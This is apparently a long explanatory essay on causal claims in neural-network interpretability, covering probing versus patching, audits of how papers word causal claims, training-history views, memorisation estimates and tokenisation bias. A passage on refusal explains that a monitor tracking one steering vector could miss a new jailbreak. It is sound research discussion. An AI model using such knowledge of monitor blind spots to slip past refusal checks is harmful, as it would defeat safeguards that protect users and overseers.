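Suppose a drug works for type B patients, but they never take it. Half of the patients who take the drug recover, and so do half of those who don't, so the drug appears from the records to do nothing. If everyone took it, three quarters would recover. A component of a network could have a hidden effect like this if it were inactive on exactly the inputs where it would make a difference.

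The theorem concerns what follows from records alone. Researchers can often conclude more by adding assumptions, such as a diagram of which variables may affect which others. Bareinboim and colleagues give rules for working out what the diagram and the records together imply, and they cite an old saying in the field, "no causes-in, no causes-out". The view is therefore too strong if it means that every causal claim needs its own experiment. But someone who doesn't intervene needs a causal assumption supported by something other than the records.

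### Knowing every weight

A network may seem to be a special case because its owner can inspect every weight. Bareinboim and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who knows the mechanisms can answer any causal question by computation or simulation. In a network, the mechanisms are the weights together with the architecture. The theorem limits what people can learn from recordings of a network but not from its weights.

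That limit applies even to complete recordings. A researcher can record the input and every activation, which leaves no hidden background factor in a single pass through the model. But the input determines every activation, so the researcher sees only one value of an activation *h* for each input. The recording does not show what the output would have been on that input if *h* had been different.

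The weights determine how changing one activation affects another, but someone still has to work out the effect. Suppose a unit's output is h + g − 3 when that is positive and 0 otherwise, where h and g are activations in the layer before. Raising h from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1 if g is 2, and makes no difference if g is 0. We can see this from the formula because the example is tiny. In a large model, the practical way to find such effects is to intervene, which full access to the weights makes easy and exact.

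Even in the tiny example, how much the output depends on h in general varies with how often g is 0 and how often it is 2, and so with which texts people give the model. Answering a question about a model's usual behaviour therefore requires a set of inputs as well as the weights.

The same is true of training, though it takes much more computation. Someone with the code, the data and the seed has enough information to determine how a model would have turned out if some structure had never formed, but doing so generally means training the altered model.

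Another problem with the objection is that people ask about things like honesty or refusal, and no weight or activation is labelled with these terms. Millière and Buckner use the term "re-description fallacy" for the idea that describing a model as a next-word predictor, or as a series of matrix multiplications, can settle what causes its behaviour.

Researchers therefore have to choose higher-level variables, and they can choose badly. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a feature that seems to represent honesty but, if all the honest texts in the test set are also formal, might just as well represent formality. Researchers need texts that are honest and informal, or formal and dishonest, to tell which it represents. A causal model at this higher level can be a faithful simplification of the detailed one, which researchers call causal abstraction. But they have to test whether it is,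 usually by patching, as with the small network that adds three numbers.

### Estimands and the refusal example

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to say exactly what they are trying to measure before they discuss what they found. They take three terms from statistics and causal inference:

- An estimand is the quantity that would answer the question if we could compute it exactly.
- An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that nobody can tell apart using the observations and interventions available.
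- An estimand is identifiable up to an equivalence class if all the hypotheses in a class give it the same value, while other classes give it other values. Measuring it then shows which class is right, but not which hypothesis within the class.

They illustrate equivalence classes with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. You can tell the filings apart with a magnet, but not by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up. The snow and fur networks likewise belong to the same class until someone forces h to a value.

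Their main example is the model that refuses harmful requests. How well the activations at some layer predict refusal is one estimand, and how much the refusal rate changes when someone sets those activations to a chosen value is another. Joshi and colleagues spell out what a positive result at each of Pearl's levels would allow a researcher to conclude:

| Result | What it supports | What it does not support |
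|---|---|---|
| Activations at a layer predict refusal | Refusal is decodable from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes the refusal rate | Intervening here affects refusal under the conditions tested | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) |
| For one prompt that got past the model, a certain change would have caused refusal | The change would have worked in this case | The same change would work on other prompts |

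The last column matters most to someone deciding whether to rely on a safeguard. Suppose a developer finds that adding a certain vector to the activations makes a model refuse more often. This shows that the vector is one way to control refusal on the prompts tested. It doesn't show that refusal normally depends on the vector, since adding it may be enough to cause refusal without being necessary. If refusal normally depends on something else, a monitor that tracks this vector could miss a new jailbreak.

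An intervention narrows the set of possible explanations but seldom leaves only one. Two models could respond identically to every patch researchers have tried but differently to the next one. Some researchers reply that a method that works can be useful even if it doesn't identify a single explanation. Joshi and colleagues answer that such methods often stop working in new conditions. For example, edits to a model's factual knowledge can fail when someone rephrases the question. Users would know when to expect such failures if they knew which assumption the result depends on.

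### How researchers word their claims

The audit by Joshi and colleagues of 186 claims in 50 papers tests whether researchers keep these levels apart. Each claim received two ratings, one for the highest of Pearl's levels that the method can support and one for the level that the wording suggests. "Predicts" counted as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. (A circuit is a group of components that together produce some behaviour.)

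Of the 185 claims with valid ratings, 99 (53.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 44% to 63%) had wording above the level of the method. The wording was one level too high in 76 cases, typically when researchers had patched activations and wrote that a component "performs" a task. It was two levels too high in 23 cases, such as when researchers had a successful probe and wrote that the model "encodes" something. The rate was 53.3% in abstracts and 52.9% elsewhere, so a shortage of space in abstracts does not seem to be the reason.

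These figures are less reliable than they look. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, made the main ratings under human oversight. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then rated the same claims. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.66 for the level of the method and 0.56 for the level of the wording, which is below the 0.6 threshold they had set in advance for substantial agreement. When Opus 4.5 repeated the task with a fixed prompt, the share of claims with a gap fell from 53.5% to 41.9%. People checked 43 of the claims against the original papers, and 84% needed no correction. The sample was also not random.

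The result also depends on how one reads a few words. When Joshi and colleagues reclassified 12 claims whose wording might only be convention, the share fell to 47.0%. They treat "encodes" as a counterfactual claim in the audit, but their checklist for other researchers lists "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. They also count "the circuit" as counterfactual because it suggests that there is only one, but elsewhere they say that failing to rule out other circuits is not a mismatch between Pearl's levels. The audit is good evidence that the field has not agreed on what its most common verbs mean, but Joshi and colleagues warn against using it to call the findings untrustworthy.

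The word "mechanistic" is just as ambiguous. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses of "mechanistic interpretability". The narrow technical use covers research that discovers the causal mechanisms by which a network's internal activations turn input into output. This requires causal methods, so describing the activations or correlating them with inputs is not enough. The broad technical use covers any study of a model's internals. The other two uses are cultural. One covers work from a particular community with roots in AI safety, and the other covers interpretability research in general.

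Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's answer. The name comes from "causal mechanism", but Saphra and Wiegreffe found that by 2024 research under this label rarely referred to causality. They think the broader technical sense may have been inevitable, since nobody can reverse engineer a network without looking inside it. Other researchers want to reserve the term for explanations that trace a complete causal path from input to output, which would exclude most of the early work that made it popular. The word "mechanistic" in a paper's title is therefore not evidence that anyone intervened on the model.

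### Stating the assumptions

A causal claim based on an intervention still depends on assumptions, so clearer wording would not solve everything. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that researchers should have to state these assumptions, as economists do when they estimate causal effects. Researchers would have to say whether they are making a causal claim, name the strategy that identifies the effect and list the assumptions behind it. They would also have to test at least one assumption and explain how their conclusions would change if the assumptions were wrong.

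According to Lin and Liu, activation patching assumes that the components under study account for all the causal pathways, that the patch does not switch on normally dormant pathways, and that the measured output reflects the behaviour of interest. A large effect from a patch does not confirm the second assumption, because the effect might have travelled through a dormant pathway. They write that "Validation is not identification" and object when researchers report such an effect as if it showed that the assumptions hold.

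Their clearest example involves sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to break activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once. Some researchers have attributed behaviour to individual features, which assumes that the autoencoder recovers units the model uses. In 2025 Patrick Leask and others trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the features in a larger one were missing from a smaller one. Features in the larger ones could also be broken down into combinations of features from the smaller ones. If the features were the model's basic units, they should not depend so much on the size of the autoencoder.

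Lin and Liu also looked at whether published papers state their assumptions. One coder examined ten papers. None had a section on assumptions, although six discussed them in part. In a second audit, two people coded 30 papers, and again none had such a section. Between 19 and 26 of the 30, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders, treated a validation result as support for a causal claim without stating the assumptions separately.

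The second audit is weak evidence because the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue. They could not have found a section in the main text, so a count of zero was almost guaranteed. They also often disagreed. Cohen's kappa, another measure on which 0 is chance agreement, was 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 for whether it substituted validation for identification. The audit of ten papers is more informative on the first point because the coder searched the main texts, but Lin and Liu chose those papers deliberately, so they may not be typical.

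The proposal does not depend on the exact counts. Lin and Liu themselves raise a more serious worry, that researchers would paste in standard paragraphs without thinking about them. They suggest that reviewers look for assumptions that an experiment could contradict. Papers without causal claims would be exempt, so researchers who had only recorded a model could comply by describing what they recorded.

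## The view that a network is explained by its training history

Experiments on a finished model show what the model depends on now, but not how it came to be that way. Saphra's essay in The Gradient criticises the neglect of that history as "interpretability creationism". It opens with the cuckoo, which leaves its eggs for other birds to raise. Europeans believed for centuries that the nesting bird was honoured to raise the chick, but its behaviour is equally consistent with the cuckoo having tricked it. Saphra argues that it would be hard to choose between these explanations without considering how cuckoos evolved, and that structures in neural networks are similarly hard to explain without considering how they developed during training.

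### Just-so stories, spandrels and vestiges

The term "just-so story" comes from Rudyard Kipling's tales for children, such as the one about how the leopard got its spots. Scientists use it for an explanation that accounts neatly for a trait but has no other evidence to support it.

Saphra thinks research on language models has plenty of these. For example, researchers have found that models tend to give similar vectors to words that are close together in a sentence's grammatical structure. This could mean that models group words by grammar. But words that belong together grammatically, like "football match", also tend to occur together, so the models may only have learned which words are often neighbours.

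Saphra favours the grammatical explanation for some models because these models learn local patterns first, and learn long-distance patterns more easily when they can build them out of short, familiar phrases. The early preference for local patterns is weak evidence, since a model that only learned which words are neighbours would start with those too. The advantage of familiar phrases is better evidence that the model builds larger units out of smaller ones.

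Evolutionary biologists had already argued about stories like these. In *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979), Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin criticised colleagues who divided an organism into separate traits and proposed a use for each. Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces that necessarily form between round arches when they support a dome. In St Mark's Basilica in Venice, mosaics fill them so well that a visitor might think the architect created the spaces for decoration. Biologists now call a trait a spandrel if it arose as a side effect of something else. The human chin is one proposed example. Gould and Lewontin also objected that biologists confused a trait's present use with the reason it arose.

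Saphra adds two older ideas from biology. One is the vestige, such as the human tailbone. The other is the dependency, something that had to exist before something else could develop, as animals needed to sense light before they could evolve complex eyes. A structure in a network could fit any of these descriptions, or it could be a working part of the finished model. Here is what we would expect from two experiments in each case:

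| What the structure is | Ablate it in the finished model | Prevent it from forming |
|---|---|---|
| Side effect | Little changes | Little changes |
| Vestige | Little changes, unless other parts have come to rely on it | Early progress may suffer, but the finished model does about as well |
| Stepping stone to a later ability | Little changes | The later ability fails to develop |
| Working part | Performance falls | Performance falls, unless the model learns another way |

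Ablation can therefore miss something that was essential during training. Saphra compares such a component to webbing that evolves for gliding before an animal develops wings. Ablation can also make a vestigial component look essential. A model might develop a better method and stop needing an attention head, but by then other components may have adjusted to cancel out the noise that the head produces. Removing the head would then hurt performance because those adjustments would remain. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Saphra gave the example of a neuron whose removal makes a model bad at French. This doesn't establish that the neuron's function is to process French, because it may just interact strongly with the rest of the model.

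Saphra accepts that some claims about a network don't require knowing its training history. People knew that eyes see long before they knew about evolution, and a finished model is enough to show that a neuron activates on certain inputs. The essay proposes only that researchers repeat any analysis of the final checkpoint on several earlier ones.

### Were some models just slower?

Saphra's example in The Gradient is *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), which compared 100 copies of the language model BERT. The copies were all further trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and differed only in the order of the training data and the initial weights of the last layer.

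The models fell into two clusters with nearly equal average accuracy on ordinary test sentences, 84.4% and 83.9%. The clusters differed on sentence pairs designed to catch models that only compare words. For example, "The dog scared the cat" does not imply "The dog was scared by the cat", although the two share their main words. On pairs like this, the larger cluster averaged 30.1% and the smaller one, with 12 models, averaged 9.6%. Both are worse than guessing, but the models in the smaller cluster relied much more on shared words.

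Juneja and colleagues found the clusters without using these trick sentences. They took two models with weights A and B, mixed them as αA + (1 − α)B for α between 0 and 1, and measured the loss of each mixture. If both models have a loss of 0.4 but the halfway mixture has a loss of 0.7, there is a barrier of at least 0.3 between them. We can picture the loss as the height of a landscape where each location is a setting of the weights. Models in the same cluster tended to share a valley, or basin, while a ridge separated them from the other cluster.

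The final models could not show whether a model's basin determined how it would handle unfamiliar sentences, or whether every model passed through the worse basin on its way to the better one and some had not yet left it. The researchers therefore looked at earlier stages of training in 100 models that had learned to recognise duplicate questions, a task that also produced two clusters. Some models near the edge of the worse cluster did move towards the better one. But the models at the centre of each cluster became more firmly attached to it, which is not what we would expect if those in the worse cluster were just slower to reach the better one.

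This observation is a real but limited refutation. Training lasted only three passes through the data, so the models might have escaped their basins with much more time. The clusters on this task also scored almost the same on trick questions (0.436 and 0.424 on a scale from 0 to 1), so it is less clear that they used different strategies. RoBERTa, a similar model with longer initial training, formed no clear clusters on the sentence task. The result also does not show that the basin itself causes the strategy. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that the distance between the models' weights may matter more than the ridge.

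### Predict, intervene, design

Saphra also co-wrote the position paper by Biderman and colleagues, who want to do more than add checkpoints to existing studies. They criticise a habit they call "fix it in post", after film-makers who leave problems to be corrected in editing. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. The pictures became more varied, but the model kept its bias. Biderman and colleagues would ask what in training produced the bias and how to avoid it.

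They propose to measure progress by three abilities, each harder than the one before:

1. Predict a property of a model before training ends, and ideally before it begins. Developers can already do this for loss, using scaling laws, which relate it to model size and computing power.
2. Intervene while training is under way, for example by changing the data when a model starts to memorise private text.
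3. Design a training procedure that reliably gives a model the properties its developers want.

In many cases, developers are still far from being able to design a model's behavior through training. For example, they might want an image generator to show each profession with its actual proportion of women. Matching those proportions in the training pictures isn't enough, and Biderman and colleagues know of no training method that works. Leaving material out of the training data has been more successful. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers removed text related to biological hazards from the training data of models with 6.9 billion weights, and the models did not acquire the targeted knowledge.

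Biderman and colleagues treat these abilities only as signs of understanding. Someone could predict a property by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a good training recipe by trying thousands of them, without knowing why the curve fits or the recipe works.

Biderman and colleagues answer four objections. Some engineers think trial and error is enough, since it has produced such capable systems. Biderman and colleagues reply that fixes found this way often fail at a different scale, and nobody can predict when. Sceptics consider networks too complex or too random for theory, but Biderman and colleagues point out that thermodynamics and genetics make good predictions about random processes. Others expect AI systems to take over the research, whether or not people can follow it. Biderman and colleagues fear that this would only produce better models faster, without explaining their failures.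 Their concern is a reason to demand explanations from automated researchers, but it doesn't show that those researchers can't provide them. Finally, some safety researchers say there is no time to wait for a theory. Biderman and colleagues agree that quick fixes are often necessary and want to add to them, not replace them.

They write that when researchers confirm an association throughout training and across different settings, "we can be confident in the link". This is right if "link" means a dependable association. Repetition makes it unlikely that the association is an accident of one seed or dataset, but a common cause present in every setting would also produce it every time. One study they cite changed the point in training at which a structure formed, which is much better evidence of causation than another observed association.

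### Developmental interpretability

In *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (2023), Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues proposed a more mathematical way to study training. They focus on phase transitions, relatively sudden changes in what a model has learned. They hope to understand a finished network by working out what each transition added, much as developmental biologists follow an embryo.

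The mathematics comes from singular learning theory, founded by Sumio Watanabe, which deals with models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, λ. Near a solution, the weight settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum occupy a volume that shrinks roughly in proportion to ε<sup>λ</sup> as ε shrinks.

With a single weight w and a loss of w<sup>2</sup>, the loss is within ε of its minimum when w is between −√ε and √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w<sup>4</sup>, it is flatter near the minimum and λ is 1/4. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) explains that for a model with d weights, λ is d/2 if the data determine every weight, and each direction that the data leave free lowers it. A low λ therefore indicates a simple solution, in the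 sense that few weights need to be exact.

The theory describes an ideal learner that considers every possible setting of the weights and favours those that best explain the data. After n examples, it favours the region where nL + λ log n is smallest, where L is the average loss in that region. Suppose solution B's loss is 0.01 lower than solution A's, but its λ is 10 higher. As data is steadily added, the learner favours A until 0.01n exceeds 10 log n, at about 9,100 examples, and then suddenly switches to B.

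Gradient descent follows a single setting of the weights, unlike this ideal learner. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that most sudden changes in training are still transitions of the kind the theory describes, because the shape of the loss landscape influences both kinds of learning. In a review posted under their article, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy called the relation between the two a missing piece of the theory.

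Estimates of λ change at recognisable moments. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists five stages that earlier work had found in a small language model. The model first learned common pairs of tokens, then longer patterns, then formed heads that attend to the previous token, and then heads that help it continue repeated sequences. Nobody had determined the main change in the fifth stage. Researchers can use the method to find a period of training that deserves a closer look, but it doesn't explain what happened then. Barez and colleagues add that nearly all this evidence is retrospective, because researchers match the changes in λ to known events after training is over.

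Hoogland wrote in a comment that the programme differs from Saphra's proposal mainly in its emphasis on phase transitions as the theory defines them. Saphra would have researchers study whatever structure interests them, whether it forms suddenly or gradually. Barez and colleagues contrast the programme with that of Biderman and colleagues, who put more weight on forecasting and changing what a model will do. Hoogland and colleagues hope to stop dangerous abilities from forming, but they aim first to explain development. They admit that the approach could fail if most important structures form gradually, or if transitions are so frequent or so large that studying them separately is no simpler than studying the whole network.

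### What watching training can establish

Observing training most directly establishes when different behaviors appear. Trott describes models whose predictions most resembled simple word frequencies at around step 1,000, and later the statistics of two-word sequences, then three-, four- and five-word sequences. Observation can establish this order for a training run even if nobody knows its cause.

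The date when a skill appears depends on how it is measured, though. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and the model's chance of getting each one right rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and then to 0.99. Its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 0.1% to 35% and then to 90%. A researcher who counts only perfect answers will date the skill later than one who tracks individual tokens, and may conclude that a structure formed before the skill when the structure actually formed after it.

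Several runs with different seeds are needed to tell whether an ability typically appears at the same point in training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) used ten seeds for each of five Pythia model sizes and found that some abilities appear abruptly and at random times. It cites earlier work in which models of the same size either solved a task reliably or failed completely, depending on the seed.

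If the order of events in training is regular enough, it can support forecasts. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language with repeated sequences. They all learned to copy these sequences between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Before that, each model formed a head that attends to the previous token. Runs in which this head formed earlier also learned to copy earlier, with a rank correlation of 0.977, and the head typically gave 975 steps' warning. The overall loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only about 50 steps' warning.

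Howe then settled on a forecasting rule before testing it on 20 new runs, ten with a wider model and less repetition and ten with a different artificial language. In 19 of them, copying began within the predicted 300-step window. The rule assumed a fixed interval between the warning sign and the skill, and it failed when Howe changed the training settings. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the weights, more than doubled that interval. A proportional rule worked better. Across 80 runs, the warning sign typically came about 84% of the way to the skill. The models were tiny and the skill had a known precursor, so the result is weak evidence about forecasting unknown abilities in large models. A warning sign can also forecast a skill without causing it, as a barometer forecasts a storm.

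The order in which skills and structures appear in training can also refute a causal claim. If a skill reliably appears before a structure, models did not need that structure to start showing the skill. Howe stated in advance that it would count against the proposed order if copying appeared before the previous-token head in any family of models. The head appeared first in all seven series of public checkpoints examined, which came from three families.

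Such a refutation needs a measure sensitive enough to detect a weak early form of the structure. It also applies only to how the skill first arises. Barez and colleagues note that different components can take over the same computation during training, so a finished model may depend on a structure that formed late.

### When the structure comes first

If the structure forms before the skill appears, the skill may depend on the structure, or both may depend on something else. Suppose a model gradually improves its vectors for individual words. A head forms once the vectors have improved by some amount, and a skill appears after twice that much improvement. The vectors improve faster with some random seeds than with others. The head will always form first, and the time it forms will perfectly predict when the skill appears, even if the skill never uses the head.

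Now suppose the skill does build on the head, and appears once the vectors have improved by that same amount after the head forms. The unaltered runs would have exactly the same dates. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher could hold back the head for 500 steps and let the vectors improve as usual:

| Run | Head forms at step | Skill begins, if it does not use the head | Skill begins, if it builds on the head |
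|---|---|---|---|
| Fast seed | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Slow seed | 1,500 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Fast seed, head held back | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |

Slowing down the word vectors would not help, because it would delay both the head and the skill under either explanation.

In Howe's experiments, a third factor, repetition in the training text, drove both the copying skill and the formation of the previous-token head. When Howe removed the repeated sequences, none of ten models learned to copy, as expected, but none formed the head either, which Howe had not expected. In another artificial language, where knowing the previous token was useful for reasons other than copying, the head formed in all ten runs in which Howe had made copying impossible. The head is therefore not enough to produce the skill. Neither experiment shows whether the head is necessary for copying. Testing that would require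 keeping the repetition and delaying only the head.

If the skill then appeared at its usual time, it did not need the head to emerge. If it was delayed by about as long as the head, that would be good evidence that it depends on the head. A shorter delay would suggest that the model had partly learned another way to perform the skill. These conclusions depend on the intervention delaying only the head. A training penalty that holds back the head might also slow the learning of the word vectors, which would delay the skill even if it never used the head.

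## The view that natural variation can stand in for an experiment

It is hard to delay one attention head without disturbing anything else, and retraining a large model is expensive. Economists have a similar problem: they can't rerun a country's history with a different minimum wage, so they have developed ways to estimate effects from natural experiments. Some AI researchers now apply these methods to training runs, using cases where one text comes earlier in training than another, or where one word just makes it into the vocabulary and a similar word just misses.

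Using natural variation in place of an experiment is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem because each method for doing so adds an assumption about causes, and the estimate is only as reliable as that assumption. Training runs often satisfy such assumptions better than economies do, because a random number generator usually sets the order of the training data.

### Comparing texts before and after a model trains on them

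Language models can recite passages from their training data, which raises concerns about privacy and copyright. But a model can also predict a passage well without having trained on it, if the passage is easy to predict. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines memorisation as a causal effect: how much better a model predicts a text than it would have without training on it.

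The second of these quantities is a counterfactual, because the model did train on the text. A researcher could use texts that the developers held back from training as a stand-in. The two groups might differ from the start, though, for example if the developers removed duplicates only from the training data. A method called difference-in-differences allows for this by comparing how much the predictions for each group change. Suppose a model gives two groups of texts these average log-probabilities, where a higher number means a better prediction:

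| Texts | Checkpoint before step g | Later checkpoint | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on at step g | −500 | −470 | +30 |
| Never trained on | −515 | −495 | +20 |

Even the second group gained 20 because the model got better at predicting texts in general. The extra 10 in the first group is the estimate of memorisation. A before-and-after comparison of the first group alone, like the one for Danish chickens, would have given an estimate of 30. Comparing the two groups only at the later checkpoint would have given 25.

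In general, let Y<sub>c</sub>(g) be the average log-probability at checkpoint c of texts that the model trained on at step g, and let Y<sub>c</sub>(∞) be the average for texts it never trained on. Then:

memorisation = [Y<sub>c</sub>(g) − Y<sub>g−1</sub>(g)] − [Y<sub>c</sub>(∞) − Y<sub>g−1</sub>(∞)]

The main assumption, called parallel trends, is that the model's predictions for both groups would have improved by the same amount if it had not trained on the first group. Nobody can check this directly. It would fail if, say, the first group contained more computer code and the model was improving faster at code than at prose. The extra improvement would then look like memorisation. Pythia's developers shuffled the training data, so texts from one step should resemble texts from any other, and the assumption is quite safe as long as the held-back texts are similar too.

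The method also assumes that training on a text has no effect before it happens. This assumption fails if a near-copy of the text appeared earlier in the data, because the model would have memorised part of the text before the first measurement and the estimate would be too low. Lesci and colleagues reduced this risk by using the Pythia models trained on data without duplicates.

The researchers studied Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. They sampled 100 texts from every 1,000 steps of training and added 2,000 texts from the held-back set. They measured how well each model predicted these roughly 16,300 texts at 96 checkpoints covering the first pass through the data.

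Lesci and colleagues found that models memorised a text most strongly right after training on it, and that this immediate effect was larger early in training. Much of the effect then faded. On average, it levelled off about 25,000 steps after the model saw the text, and for many groups of texts it was no longer statistically significant by the end of the first pass. At the end, memorisation was strongest for the texts that the models saw last. Larger models memorised more and forgot less, while the smallest had no lasting memorisation. The pattern in the model with 410 million weights predicted the pattern in the one with 12 billion well.

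This suggests that developers who must include sensitive text should put it early in training. Why this would help is less certain. Lesci and colleagues think the learning rate may explain the pattern, since large weight changes late in a run would overwrite what the model learned earlier, and the changes in Pythia get smaller towards the end. But every Pythia model followed the same kind of schedule, so the learning rate was always low for late texts. Researchers would have to train models with a different schedule to find out whether position matters by itself.

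### How the first result on data order changed

*Pythia* (2023) had already tested whether the order of training data affects memorisation, and concluded that it hardly does. The prediction was that models would memorise later text more, so late batches should contain more memorised sequences. Instead, the number of memorised sequences per batch for the largest model fitted a Poisson distribution extremely well, as it would if those sequences were scattered through the data at a constant rate.

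Lesci and colleagues suspect that the two studies disagree because they measured memorisation differently and used different statistics. A count of memorised sequences treats each text as either memorised or not. If training on a text late in the run makes the model a billion times more likely to reproduce it, but the probability is still tiny, the count doesn't change. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) supports their suspicion. It found that a strict test, which requires the model to reproduce 32 tokens exactly, lags behind a token-by-token measure, on which much of the memorisation in Pythia happens before step 20,000.

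Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, provided stronger evidence while working on a different problem. They wanted developers to be able to prove that someone else's model is a copy or a modified version of their own. Their test has three steps:

1. Record the probability that the suspect model gives to each of many texts from the developer's training data.
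2. Calculate the rank correlation between these probabilities and the order in which the developer's model saw the texts.
3. Compare it with the correlations for randomly shuffled orders.

If the suspect model is unrelated to the developer's training run, the true order is just another random order and should not stand out. This holds whatever the texts are about, because chance alone decided where each text went. For the same reason, a correlation in the developer's own model must be an effect of the order, apart from a small and exactly known probability of coincidence. The shuffling therefore works as an experiment on memorisation, although nobody designed it as one.

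Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models from the Pythia and OLMo families give higher probabilities to texts they saw later in training. The correlations were typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so order explains at most about 1% of the variation in rank. But with a million texts, the standard error is about 0.001, so even a correlation of 0.01 is ten standard errors from zero. When they tested the data order of one Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights on a model of the same size that had seen its data in a different order, the correlation was close to zero, as expected.

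Biderman, who also led the work on *Pythia*, and colleagues now describe the original prediction as confirmed. They add that recency isn't the only factor, because other researchers found that models absorb text most readily around 10% to 20% of the way through training. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) found that the number of texts the largest Pythia model has memorised at each checkpoint grows more slowly than the amount of training, but this total combines new memorisation with forgetting and doesn't show which part of the data the model remembers best.

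The test also gave evidence (p = 10<sup>−60</sup>) that pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use to study training, learned from the data with duplicates, contrary to its documentation. Anyone who relied on the documented order for that model would have been comparing the wrong texts. An experimenter who sets the data order is less likely to have this problem than someone who reconstructs it from another team's files.

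### Regression discontinuity at the edge of the vocabulary

Before a language model reads a text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. If "hello" is in the vocabulary, it becomes one token. If not, it might become "he" and "llo". Ideally, the probability the model assigns to a word wouldn't depend on how the word is split. We can't measure whether it does just by comparing words inside and outside the vocabulary, because the words inside are generally more common.

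*Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem with regression discontinuity, a method that works when a cutoff on some scale determines who gets a treatment. For example, if students who score at least 60 on a test get a scholarship, those who score 59 and those who score 60 are probably very similar, so a jump in later earnings between them is probably due to the scholarship.

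Common tokenisers create such a cutoff. Byte-pair encoding starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a collection of text, and adds the combined pair to the vocabulary. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a size the developer chose beforehand, such as 32,000. Running it further shows which tokens would have been added next. The 31,990th and 32,010th candidates are about equally common, but only the first is added to the vocabulary.

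Lesci and colleagues took the tokens in a window of 5,000 around the cutoff and calculated the average log-probability that the model gave to the characters of each. They then fitted this equation:

log-probability = f(rank) + ψ × W

Here f is a straight line that captures any gradual change with rank, W is 1 for tokens in the vocabulary and 0 for the others, and ψ is the size of the jump at the cutoff. The method assumes that without the cutoff, the average log-probability would change smoothly with rank.

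For a model with 57 million weights and a vocabulary of 32,000, the average log-probability was −7.72 just inside the cutoff and −10.60 just outside. The jump of 2.88 means that the model assigns the same characters about 17.8 times (e<sup>2.88</sup>) as much probability if they form a single token. In a model with 850 million weights, the jump was around 1, a factor of about 2.7.

An effect of this kind is unavoidable at the start of training. An untrained model gives each of 32,000 tokens the same probability, so the negative log-probability is log 32,000, or about 10.4, for one token and twice that for two. Lesci and colleagues prove that a perfect model would have no such difference. In the small model, the difference dropped sharply within 2,000 steps, but then slowly grew again.

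Regression discontinuity fails if anything else changes at the cutoff. If a developer chose the vocabulary size to include a particular group of words, those words might also differ in other ways from the ones just outside. The method can also fail if the fitted curve has the wrong shape, because a steep but continuous change near the cutoff can look like a jump. In this case, the estimates were unstable with windows smaller than 500 tokens but steady with at least 1,000 on each side, and more flexible curves gave similar answers. Even so, the result applies directly only to tokens near the cutoff, so it doesn't show what would happen if a developer removed "the" from the vocabulary.

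Lesci and colleagues still had to train their own models, because developers of open models rarely publish which tokens narrowly missed being included in the vocabulary. But with this method, they didn't have to train a separate model for every vocabulary they wanted to compare.

### Seeds as randomization

Changing the seed of a training run is also a kind of experiment. If several runs differ only in the seed that sets the data order, and the resulting models behave differently, the data order caused the difference. It is much harder to learn from such runs whether some structure inside the models causes their behaviour.

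Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. A model could get every training answer right by checking either that there were as many opening as closing brackets or that the brackets were properly nested, so that no bracket closed before it opened. The two rules give different answers for a string like "))((", which has equal numbers but isn't nested. Li and colleagues left such strings out of the training data and used 1,000 of them to test which rule each model had learned.

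The researchers trained 15 models for each of 18 combinations of settings, such as the number of layers, pairing each of five seeds for the initial weights with each of three seeds for the data order. Nearly all the models correctly judged strings like those in the training data, but their judgments of the new strings varied a lot. Both kinds of seed mattered about equally, and in some cases changing just one of them moved the share of new strings judged according to the nesting rule by more than 90 percentage points. Because the seeds were set independently of everything else, this is good evidence that initial weights and data order each affect which rule a model learns.

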